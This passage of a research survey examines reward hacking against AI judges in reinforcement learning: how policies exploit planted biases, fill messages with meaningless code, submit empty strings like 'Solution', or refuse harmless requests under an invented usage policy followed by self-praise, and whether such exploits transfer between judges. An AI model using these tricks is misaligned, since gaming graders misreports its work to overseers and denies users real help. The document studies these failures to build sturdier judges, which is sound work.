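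They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, and planted one of four biases in each run. They counted hacking as starting at the step when both the reward gap and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature exceeded fixed thresholds. Policies exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations of dataset and bias.

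| Feature that earns the bonus | Start on VerInstruct (step) | Start on HealthBench (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Warm, polite tone | Not exploited | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| Fixed format | 301 | Not exploited |

Whether a policy finds a flaw depends on the task as well as the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that a warm tone is too rare in instruction-following answers, and a rigid format too rare in medical ones, for the policy to discover the bonus in time. They also found that, within each dataset, hacking began earlier for features that were more strongly associated with good answers during the first 60 steps, probably because ordinary training was already making those features more common. This evidence is only suggestive, since each dataset had just three exploited biases.

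Unlike Su's runs, CHERRL includes a control, a policy trained on the same tasks without the bonus. On a separate test of instruction following, that control scored 33.3%, while the policies trained on VerInstruct with a planted bias scored 23.7% to 27.3%. Some of the exploiting policies did relatively well on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers to general questions, and the researchers suspect that this judge also rewarded the exploits. If so, the exploits transferred to a judge with no planted bias. The Arena-Hard scores are inconsistent, though. The self-praising policy trained on VerInstruct scored 10.5 against its control's 8.5, but the one trained on HealthBench scored 8.5 against its control's 10.6.

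Each CHERRL policy trained on one dataset, and nobody tested it with the same bonus on the other. This test would measure transfer with little extra work. It would be most revealing for the policy that learnt a warm tone on HealthBench, because the policy trained from scratch on VerInstruct never found that bonus. A researcher could move the HealthBench policy to VerInstruct and compare it with the control from HealthBench. If it used the tone more often than the control, that would show that an exploit can spread to an environment that would not have taught it within the same training time. The format bias would allow the same test in the opposite direction.

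Replacing the tone bonus with one for self-praise would make the grader more independent, although the judges would still share the same underlying model, Qwen3.5-27B, and any biases it already has. If the transferred policy kept its warm tone but did not take up self-praise any faster than the control, it would have learnt a habit rather than how to search for bonuses. The word bias is less suitable for this test because the rewarded words differ between the datasets, with "empower" in one and "feel free" in the other.

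### One verifier for several kinds of task

Developers who find an exploit in a shared judge can fix it for every task at once. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) did this for the benchmark in *Gaia2*, where agents use simulated phone apps such as email and a calendar. The verifier checks every action that changes something against a reference list. It requires exact matches for details such as an email's identifier and uses an AI judge for free text such as the body of a message.

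When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent learnt to exploit it in search tasks, which ask for a fact hidden in the apps. The agent filled its final message with increasingly complex code. In one example, the judge accepted a message that introduces an answer about the user's calendar but continues with nested template commands and gives no usable information. Froger and colleagues added a task-independent check on message style, which they report prevented further hacking.

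In a hand-labelled set of 450 trajectories, 99% of the ones the verifier accepted were correct. As with the SimpleQA grader, the agents had not trained against the verifier, so this figure is poor evidence that it resists exploits.

The search tasks were unusually easy to exploit. The final message is the only action that changes anything in a successful search, so fooling the AI judge is almost enough to earn the reward. Most other tasks also require actions such as booking a cab or updating a contact, and an agent that only fooled the judge would still fail the exact checks on those actions. The same exploit could therefore be accepted often in search tasks and rarely elsewhere, even though every task uses the same verifier.

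Froger and colleagues give no exploit rates and do not report whether the agent also wrote code into its messages in other tasks. The general repair shows that they thought the flaw mattered beyond search, but not that the exploit had spread. To measure transfer, they would need to run the agent from just before the repair on the other kinds of task with the old verifier, alongside a control trained with the repaired verifier. Counting messages that contain meaningless code would give the attempt rate, and the verifier's decisions would give the acceptance rate.

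The same verifier could also help separate the effects of a judge's model from those of its prompts. Froger and colleagues tuned the prompts for Llama 3.3 70B, but the verifier still agreed with 96% of the human labels when it used Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7, compared with 98% for Llama. Running the exploiting agent's messages through the old verifier with each model would show whether the exploit depended on Llama. Continuing to train that agent alongside the control, with the repaired verifier, would then show whether it finds a new exploit sooner than the control does.

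## Keeping the answers and changing the judge

Regrading a policy's saved answers with other judges, as proposed for Su's exploited policy, keeps the attempt rate fixed, so any difference in reward comes from what the judges accept. It also requires a reference check, because when two judges disagree, either could be wrong.

Because some judges are more lenient than others, the researcher can have each judge score answers from before and after training, then compare that judge's two false-positive rates. If the rate rises only for the judge that gave the reward, the policy has learned to exploit a weakness specific to that judge. If it rises for other judges too, they share at least part of the weakness.

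### How much of an exploit carries over

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, re-scored answers from a model that had learnt to produce answers that passed its own grading. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each question and marked them without seeing the correct one, and training favoured the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Zhou checked the final answers on 1,319 test questions against the known results.

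Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but they contained arithmetic errors.

Accuracy was low because Zhou made the policy reply in a format that suppressed its reasoning, and this affects the size of the result. Let A be the policy's accuracy, F the judge's false-positive rate and M the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The gap between the pass rate and the accuracy is then

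gap = (1 − A) × F − A × M,

which can never exceed 1 − A. When Zhou let the policy reason, its accuracy was 84% and the gap only about 9 points. Undeserved acceptance of this kind is therefore mostly a problem on tasks that the policy usually fails, which are also the tasks on which planted exploits took hold in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*.

Zhou also trained a control with the same method but rewarded it for matching the known answer. Its accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap hardly changed, so the judge's reward caused the inflation.

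Zhou then gave the first policy's answers to four other judges. The table shows the false-positive rates Zhou reports, which are the shares of wrong answers that each judge accepted. The last two columns are calculated from these rates. The first divides the rise in each judge's rate by the rise in the training judge's rate, and the second divides it by the share of wrong answers that the judge rejected before the policy was trained.

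| Judge | Before | After | Rise (points) | Share of training judge's rise | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 25.5 | 100% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 8.8 | 35% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 15.4 | 60% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 24.8 | 97% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 19.7 | 77% | 46% |

All four judges accepted more wrong answers after the training, although none of them had supplied any reward. The exploit worked better on Qwen3-14B than on Gemma relative to the training judge's rise, but better on Gemma relative to how far each judge's acceptance rate could still rise. Gemma had accepted 76% of wrong answers at the start, so its rate could rise by at most 24 points.

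The choice between points and share of headroom also determines whether model family seems to matter. Scores from both of the other Qwen judges rose by more points than scores from Llama and Gemma, as one would expect if models in the same family share weaknesses. But Gemma lost a larger share of its headroom than either of those Qwen judges. The exploit affected Llama least on both scales, and Llama was the only judge whose rank stayed the same.

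The share of the training judge's rise estimates how much of the extra undeserved reward would remain after a change of judge. Headroom is better for comparing judges that started at different levels. A developer choosing a replacement judge should probably look first at the final rate of accepting wrong answers. Gemma ended up accepting slightly more of them than the training judge did, so switching to it would have removed none of the undeserved reward.

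Zhou's summary measure is discrimination, the share of correct answers that a judge accepts minus the share of wrong ones. Llama's discrimination fell from 27 points to 8, and the training judge's fell from 31 to 6. More than half of Llama's drop came from rejecting more correct answers, which has nothing to do with accepting the exploit. Adding the false-positive rates back to discrimination gives the share of correct answers accepted, which for Llama fell from 75% before the training to 65% after it. For the other judges, this share changed by less than 2 points.

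These rates come from one training run, the most conservative of three. Each stage had about 1,050 wrong answers, which gives Llama's rise of 8.8 points a standard error of about 2. The rise is therefore unlikely to be sampling noise, but its exact share of the training judge's rise is uncertain. Zhou doesn't report how the other judges scored the control's answers.

A second experiment partly fills that gap. Zhou repeated the training five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. Gemma's false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82% in three runs and did not rise in the other two. Qwen3-4B then re-scored three of the five runs. Its false-positive rate rose from 35% to 62% and 64% for two policies that had learnt to convince Gemma, and fell to 31% for one that had not. The unsuccessful policy had gone through the same training, so it is a good control, but there is only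 one.

Qwen's rise in those two runs was about as large as Gemma's, but only 60% of the rise had carried over from Qwen to Gemma. The amount that carries over between two judges can therefore depend on which one was used to train the policy.

### Family, size and prompt

Empty answers such as "Solution" are even easier to re-score, because they need no trained policy. Zhao and colleagues gave ten such strings to twelve judges on five sets of questions. Unlike Zhou's judges, each of these also saw a reference answer. The table shows how often six of the twelve judges accepted "Solution" as correct on general questions, on GSM8K and on problems from AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition.

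| Judge | General questions | GSM8K | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.2% | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0% | 25.4% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 69.6% | 82.2% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o | 22.2% | 40.1% | 10.2% |
| o1 | 1.6% | 29.3% | 0.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | under 1% | 5.9% | 37.8% |

On these strings, the largest Qwen model behaved much more like the largest Llama model than like the smaller Qwen model. In that case, it would have helped to choose a smaller judge from the same company, but not one from another company. Size didn't reliably predict acceptance either. Across the Qwen2.5 family, acceptance was lowest for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, rose at 1.5 to 3 billion, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The smallest model was also nearly useless as a judge, because its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed with people's barely more often than chance.

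Two judges can also be independent in one environment and share a flaw in another, even for a single fixed exploit. Replacing Qwen2.5-72B with Claude 4 Sonnet would remove almost all the undeserved reward for "Solution" on general questions, but "Solution" would still be rewarded on more than a third of AIME problems. With o1 as the replacement, the remaining undeserved reward would be on the easy maths.

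How a judge reaches its verdict matters as much as which model it is. Zhao and colleagues had the judge reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts. This cut Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate for the empty strings on general questions from 51% to 5%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K from 13% to 88%.

Zhou found a starker case when Llama-3.1-8B judged programs. With a strict prompt, it accepted none of the wrong programs and only 10% of the correct ones. With a more balanced prompt, it accepted 92% of the wrong programs and 97% of the correct ones. A researcher who re-scored an exploit with only the strict prompt would conclude that the exploit did not carry over, when the judge was actually rejecting nearly everything. Any re-scoring should therefore report how often each judge accepts correct answers.

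Whether a judge comes from the same family as the training reward may still matter for exploits that a policy learns over a long run. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a policy on rubric rewards and used two judges to compare it with the untrained model. Under Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training reward, the policy gained 17.7 points of coverage and lost 8.2 points on physicians' criteria. Under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it gained 5.5 and lost 28.1. Both judges showed a gain in coverage and a loss on physicians' criteria, but the loss was much smaller under the judge related to the training reward.

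One judge being stricter overall can't explain that difference, because each judge scored both models and a constant bias would cancel out. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a similar argument to distinguish reward hacking from judge bias. Every 20 steps, it scores the same answers with the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. It argues that bias alone would shift the whole curve without bending it downwards. This assumes the bias stays constant. If the second judge gives long answers lower scores and training makes answers longer, its scores will fall even when the content is no worse. Comparing two judges can't show whether the content or the bias caused the fall, so people still need to check some answers.

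### Weak and strong training judges

Medical and scientific questions often have no single correct answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, therefore uses a panel of three stronger judges from different model families (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) as its reference check. The panel and the training judge receive the same rubric and grading prompt, so only the model differs. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, twice in each field, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B).

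The researchers checked the answers to 300 prompts every 25 training steps. For each criterion in a rubric, let w be its weight. Let N be 1 if the training judge now credits the criterion but did not at the previous check, and J be 1 if all three panel members reject it. Summed over all criteria and prompts,

exploitation rate = Σ(w × N × J) / Σ(w × N).

This is the share of newly earned credit that the whole panel considers undeserved.

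| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Unlike Zhou's false-positive rate, the exploitation rate can rise just because honest progress slows. Suppose 39 of 100 new credits are undeserved. If the policy later earns the same 39 undeserved credits but only 21 deserved ones, the rate rises from 39% to 65% without any increase in exploits. Mahmoud and colleagues report that training produced more undeserved credits of the same kinds, so slower progress does not fully explain the rise.

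A test outside the training set-up supports their reading. On HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians, the policy trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge improved for longer and kept its gain. The exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points when the researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so larger policies had the problem too.

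After training, the weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one. Before training, on the same policy's answers, the weak judge's false-positive rate was only about twice the strong judge's on medical criteria and 3.6 times on scientific ones. A judge's error rate on ordinary answers therefore probably understates how much worse a weak judge will be once a policy trains against it.

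The mix of failures was similar despite the difference in volume. Of the 53,447 undeserved credits, 36% went to answers that met only part of a compound criterion, 35% to answers where the judge inferred content that wasn't stated, and 29% to answers that were on topic but missed the specific claim. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general limits of grading by rubric rather than weaknesses of one model.

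That conclusion is plausible, but a similar mix is only indirect evidence of a shared flaw. The categories are broad, and two judges could make the same types of mistake on different answers. A direct test would have GPT-OSS-120B re-score the answers that had fooled GPT-4o-mini, and vice versa. The panel's verdicts don't provide this comparison because they concern each training judge separately.

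The lower rates under the strong judge are also somewhat uncertain. Human experts labelled about 3,200 criteria in each field, and GPT-OSS-120B matched those labels about as well as the panel members did. All scored near 80 out of 100, so when the panel overrules GPT-OSS-120B, the panel may sometimes be wrong. GPT-4o-mini matched the experts less well, scoring 76 in medicine and 75 in science, so the contrast between the two training judges is more reliable than the exact rate for the strong one. Each configuration also had only one training run.

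Re-scoring with a new model but the same rubric used in training cannot detect a flaw in the rubric. Using the training rubrics, the panel of three models preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubrics, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. It rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something in the answer, so the policy could raise its score by adding material.

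Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, compared more judges by training two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K in 12 combinations of policy and judge. As in Zhou's experiment, the judges saw no reference answer. Wang measures the depth of hacking with the headroom formula from the earlier table,

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀),

where F₀ is the judge's false-positive rate before training. By steps 101 to 150, the smaller policy had taken up 37% of the headroom of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 67% of that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 85% of that of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge. Judges of similar size thus differed by more than a factor of two. Within each family, the larger judge was harder to fool.

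Depth was negatively correlated with how well the judge could tell right from wrong answers at the start, which Wang measured as the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The rank correlation was −0.69, with a wide interval from −0.94 to −0.14. A control rewarded for correct answers improved the larger policy's accuracy by 5 points, while no judge improved it by more than 4. For the smaller policy, even the correct-answer reward gave no detectable gain, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judges.

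Alternatively, the gap in ability between the policy and the judge may matter more than the judge itself. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes hacking as worse when the judge is weaker than the policy, and in its baseline a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy quickly exploited the smaller Flash Lite judge. Two comparisons that Wang specified in advance suggest the opposite. In one, the judge that was further ahead of its policy was exploited about 3.5 times sooner. But most of Wang's judges were at least as large as the policy, and 12 combinations were too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

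The choice of judge doesn't always make a visible difference. *QUBRIC* (2026) trained policies with three different judges and the same rubrics, and a separate evaluation judge scored the policies about equally. All three training judges may have been capable enough for that task. Overall quality is also an imprecise measure of exploitation, since two policies can reach the same score with different numbers of exploits.

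Wang also re-scored the answers that had fooled the training judge, using a judge that had not trained the policy, Llama-3.2-3B. Exploits learnt against the weakest Qwen judge hardly transferred, taking up 5% of Llama's headroom for one policy and −18% for the other. The negative figure means Llama accepted those answers less often than the policy's ordinary mistakes. Exploits learnt against the two larger Qwen judges took up between 7% and 36%. Zhou's figure of 17% for a larger Llama model falls within that range, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

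A better training judge reduces the number of exploits, but these results suggest that the ones that still earn reward may also fool other judges. Wang looked for a difference in kind between exploits of the weak and the strong Qwen judges and found none, since simple arithmetic slips were about equally common in both. Some answers counted as exploits of the largest judge were also correct, and the checking program had misread them. The pattern therefore needs to be tested in a larger experiment before anyone relies on it.

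### Changing the judge and the task together

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found an exploit that still worked after a much larger change. They trained small Qwen3 judges to imitate the scores of a bigger model, gpt-oss-120b. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. They then used the small judges to train policies on general requests, and had gpt-oss-120b re-score the policies' outputs.

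Policies trained with the judges that scored immediately eventually earned almost the maximum reward from the training judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell, so the exploit did not transfer to it. With the reasoning judges, both scores rose, which would normally indicate real improvement.

Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that gpt-oss-120b had been just as easy to fool. The policy that started from Llama-3.1-8B refused harmless requests, citing an invented usage policy that forbade exactly what the user had asked for. It then added text that marked the end of its response, followed by a favourable assessment of its own refusal. All 100 outputs they inspected followed this strategy. Changing the judge's prompt to target the strategy did not stop gpt-oss-120b from accepting it.

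The policy also did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark with different requests and a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares two answers instead of scoring one. The policy scored 89.6% against the baseline model on creative writing and 39.1% on hard prompts. A second policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% and 86.2%. Its outputs included made-up requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own.

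The requests, judge model, prompt and scoring format all changed, so this comparison is close to the lower right cell of the four-cell design, which has dissimilar tasks and an independent grader. The grader is not fully independent, because OpenAI made both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 and their training may overlap. The comparison also uses a benchmark score rather than an exploit rate, and it lacks a control trained with a sound reward. Two other policies in the study, which started from Qwen models, scored much lower. Still, a policy that has learnt to refuse ordinary requests should do very badly at creative writing, so its high score there is strong evidence that the exploit worked on GPT-4.1.

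The study also suggests why some judges share a flaw. The reasoning judges had learnt from both the written reasoning and the scores of gpt-oss-120b. When Liu and colleagues trained the judges only to match the scores, policies still fooled the training judge but no longer fooled gpt-oss-120b. Yet the two kinds of 4-billion-parameter judge had agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well on ordinary answers, at 85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

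Agreement on ordinary answers therefore did not reliably predict whether two judges shared an exploit. Learning from the same written reasoning seems to have mattered more, though it was not sufficient. When judges learnt from very short reasoning, about 43 tokens on average instead of 982, the policies trained against them mostly fooled only their own training judge.

### A judge that answers first

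Zhou proves, under simple assumptions, that requiring several judges to agree cannot remove a weakness they all share. Zhou's remedy is to change how one judge works. Zhou first told Qwen3-4B, which could see the policy's answer, to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer when uncertain. It still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers.

In the successful version, the judge had to write down its own final answer before comparing, and the grader accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, although the judge could still see the policy's answer. This test used only 128 questions, so 1.2% means the grader accepted about one wrong answer. On the full test set, Zhou hid the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem. The false-positive rate was 1.0%, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers.

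The same model had accepted 90.6% of those wrong answers when it scored them directly. In the earlier re-scoring, replacing the model had reduced the rate to 56.8% at best. For this exploit, changing the procedure that the judges shared reduced the rate far more than changing the model did, so the flaw came mainly from the procedure.

The method works because the judge can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. If it solves a share s of the problems that the policy got wrong, and its own answer doesn't depend on the policy's, then

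F ≤ 1 − s.

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems when it could reason, so its false-positive rate as a judge should not exceed 7%. In the first attempt the rate was 71.9%, which shows that seeing the policy's answer influenced the judge's supposedly independent solution. Zhou also used the hidden-answer version as the reward during training. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy did not improve.

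The formula also implies that a judge that can't solve the task offers little protection. Zhou found this with programming problems. For each problem, the judge chose one of 16 programs, and Zhou measured how much more often the judge accepted its choice than that choice passed hidden tests. Committing first reduced this gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 59 to 64 for one with 1.7 billion.

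Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the same limit with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight short programs per round for 12 rounds, and each round built on the two best programs so far. Half of a program's score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which used a standard judging template from the evaluation library DeepEval. Gozel counted a program as gaming the evaluation if it scored at least 0.8 but failed tests that were hidden during the search. Gaming occurred on two of the four tasks. The table gives the number of gaming programs out of 96 for each of the two runs on those tasks.

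| Task | Standard judge | Judge that commits first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Parsing durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

On the interval task, the winning program merged intervals that did not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The standard judge cited the line responsible as a reason for full marks. The problem disappeared when the judge committed to its own solution first.

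On the duration task, the judge's own solution accepted some badly formed input and passed only two thirds of the hidden checks. Programs that matched it were therefore rewarded for making the same mistake. In one run, the final programs also passed exactly two thirds of the hidden checks, but the evaluation gave them 0.99 out of 1. This is consistent with Zhou's formula, which allows any false-positive rate up to 100% when the judge cannot solve the problem.

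Gozel proposes checking this in advance by asking the judge to solve each task and running hidden tests on its solutions. With three attempts per task, Opus 4.8 never solved the duration task and solved the interval task only once. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task every time, and only 4 of 96 programs fooled it there, even with the standard template. The judge's skill at the particular task mattered more than its overall strength.

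The check also casts some doubt on the perfect result for the interval task. The judge relies on one solution per run, and that solution was evidently correct in both runs. If the judge's true success rate were one in three, it would be right both times only one time in nine. Three attempts are too few to establish the rate, but more runs might well have included a failure. The protection would depend less on luck if the judge solved the task several times and its answer were used only when the solutions agreed.

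If many environments use a judge that commits to its own answer first, they still share a grader, but exploits that fool it should transfer less between them. An empty "Solution" or an invented usage policy contains no answer to compare with the judge's. To fool it, the policy would have to reproduce the judge's mistakes, which usually differ from one problem to the next. An exploit could still transfer if the judge makes a mistake systematically, such as accepting badly formed input wherever a task involves parsing.

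Developers who rely on ready-made judges don't yet have this protection. Gozel examined the default judge configurations in eight widely used evaluation frameworks and found 24 where the method could apply. None made the judge commit to an answer first. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the candidate answer already in view, an approach that had failed in Zhou's test. Gozel traced all nine to a single prompt by a typo that developers had copied with it.

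## Estimating how much grading error is common-mode

Judges from different companies can accept the same wrong answers, so listing the parts that graders share isn't enough to estimate how much of the grading error in a training mix is common-mode. The estimate requires measuring how often the graders fail together. Reliability engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s, because a backup is little use if it fails whenever the main system does.

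### Programs that fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs every version and takes the majority output. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and explains that it stayed rare because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Its appeal depends on the versions failing independently. Two versions that each fail on one input in a thousand would then fail together on one input in a million.

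Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared their outputs with a separate reference program's. 23 of the programs were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if they failed independently.

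About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove one-off mistakes more easily than common ones, leaving mostly faults that many people make. The faults left in debugged graders could be skewed toward common mistakes in the same way.

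Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original claim covered only one small program, and they said explicitly that N-version programming might still be useful.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same specification but used AI coding agents instead of students. It combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test.

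| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | about 126 | about 115 |

Programs often failed the same tests even when the agent or the language differed. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least one test, 81 failed exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

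Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. More than half of the 387 came from one program that failed 10,469 times, which two better programs could always outvote. Voting removed nearly all the isolated errors but not the common one. The remaining 131 is almost exactly the average we would get if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests, because any group with at least two of those 18 would then fail 419 times. No group failed more than 419 times.

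In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on a broader set of tasks, consisting of 224 programming problems. On ordinary tests, 65.9% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance predicts. The figure was 71.8% on edge cases, but there were about twice as many edge-case tests, which makes a given correlation easier to detect. They also calculated how much a majority vote would gain if failures were independent. Votes among three and five programs achieved 43% and 44% of that gain, respectively, but less than 30% when one model had written all the programs. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

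### The beta-factor

Engineers often summarise dependence in a single number, the beta-factor, which goes back to Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*. It is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause:

β = λ_c / (λ_c + λ_i),

where λ_c is the rate of failures from common causes and λ_i the rate of independent ones. If a grader wrongly accepts 100 answers and 30 of those errors come from a flaw that affects every grader, β is 0.3.

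The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) separates the root cause of a failure from the coupling mechanism that spreads it to several components. For graders, a bug in the code that reads exit codes would be a root cause, and the shared import that carries it into forty environments would be the coupling mechanism. A developer can fix the bug or use different harnesses, but only using different harnesses also limits how many environments the next bug affects.

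The basic model assumes that a common cause affects every component, but a harness flaw affects only the environments that run that harness. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, address a similar problem in industrial control software by grouping components by the coupling mechanisms they share. They note that most such models take their parameters from operating records. The equivalent for graders would be a log of exploits listing every environment where each one worked.

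Without such a log, a researcher can compare graders in pairs and calculate the correlation of their errors. When errors are rare, this correlation nearly equals the share of errors that come from a common cause. If two graders each err with a small probability p, and a common cause accounts for a share β of those errors, they err together with probability about βp, and the correlation is close to β. False-positive rates of 50% or more, like those in the previous section, are far too high for this approximation.

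### The effective number of graders

Let n graders score the same answers, and let each grader's error be 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. If every error has variance σ² and r is the mean correlation over all pairs, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With m independent graders it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of graders,

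n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This equals n when r is 0 and 1 when r is 1. As n grows, it approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.4 no number of graders is worth more than 2.5 independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine judge models from seven families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The mean correlation of the judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. Panels of five were already worth 1.96 on average.

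Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority vote would be if the same judges erred independently. The simulation kept each judge's typical mistakes and allowed for some items being harder than others. It predicted about 94% accuracy. The real panel reached 72.0%, a gap of 22 points, and the best single judge scored 71.8%. On two other datasets, the gaps were 14.0 and 7.6 points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers.

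Some of this correlation may come from the reference. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. If nine judges all choose a defensible minority reading, all nine count as wrong. Errors in any reference check have the same effect, so a weak reference will usually make graders look more dependent than they are.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) compared error correlations between judges that shared a model and judges that didn't. Its 21 judges combined seven models, each from a different family, with three prompts, and checked whether product listings supported claims about the product. The mean error correlation was 0.36, which made the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 for pairs that used the same model with different prompts and 0.34 for pairs with different models. By the formula, seven different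 models with one prompt each would be equivalent to about 2.3 independent judges, so the other 14 combinations added only about 0.3.

A panel worth 2.6 judges can still be useful. In *SynthAVE*, the full panel was about three points more accurate than its best member, whereas Kohli's panel did no better than its best member. The comparison probably overstates the *SynthAVE* panel's accuracy, because for 89% of the products the reference label was one the panel had already agreed with. Neither study measured how much sharing a prompt raises the correlation between two judges, since the *SynthAVE* figure for different models mixes pairs that share a prompt with pairs that don't.

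Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied far more models but used a different measure, how often two models picked the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. The average was 60% for 71 models on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% for 349 models on another, where random choice would give 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If agreement has kept rising as models become more accurate, replacing one strong judge with another adds less independence than it used to.

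Kim's measure applies to judges that commit to their own answer before grading, since they accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. If such a judge fails on 40% of the problems that the policy got wrong, and gives the policy's answer in 42% of those failures, its false-positive rate is about 17%. As a result, when Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade another's, the grades overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge. The measure doesn't apply directly to judges that only accept or reject, because they can be wrong in only one way.

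### From a panel of judges to a training mix

The members of a panel all grade the same answers, so their errors can be correlated across those answers. Environments contain different tasks and share no answers, but their errors can be correlated across training runs instead. For each run, the researcher records the rate of rewarded exploits in every environment, then calculates the correlation between two environments' rates across runs. Trying a set of known exploits in every environment could serve the same purpose with fewer resources, but it would miss exploits nobody has thought of.

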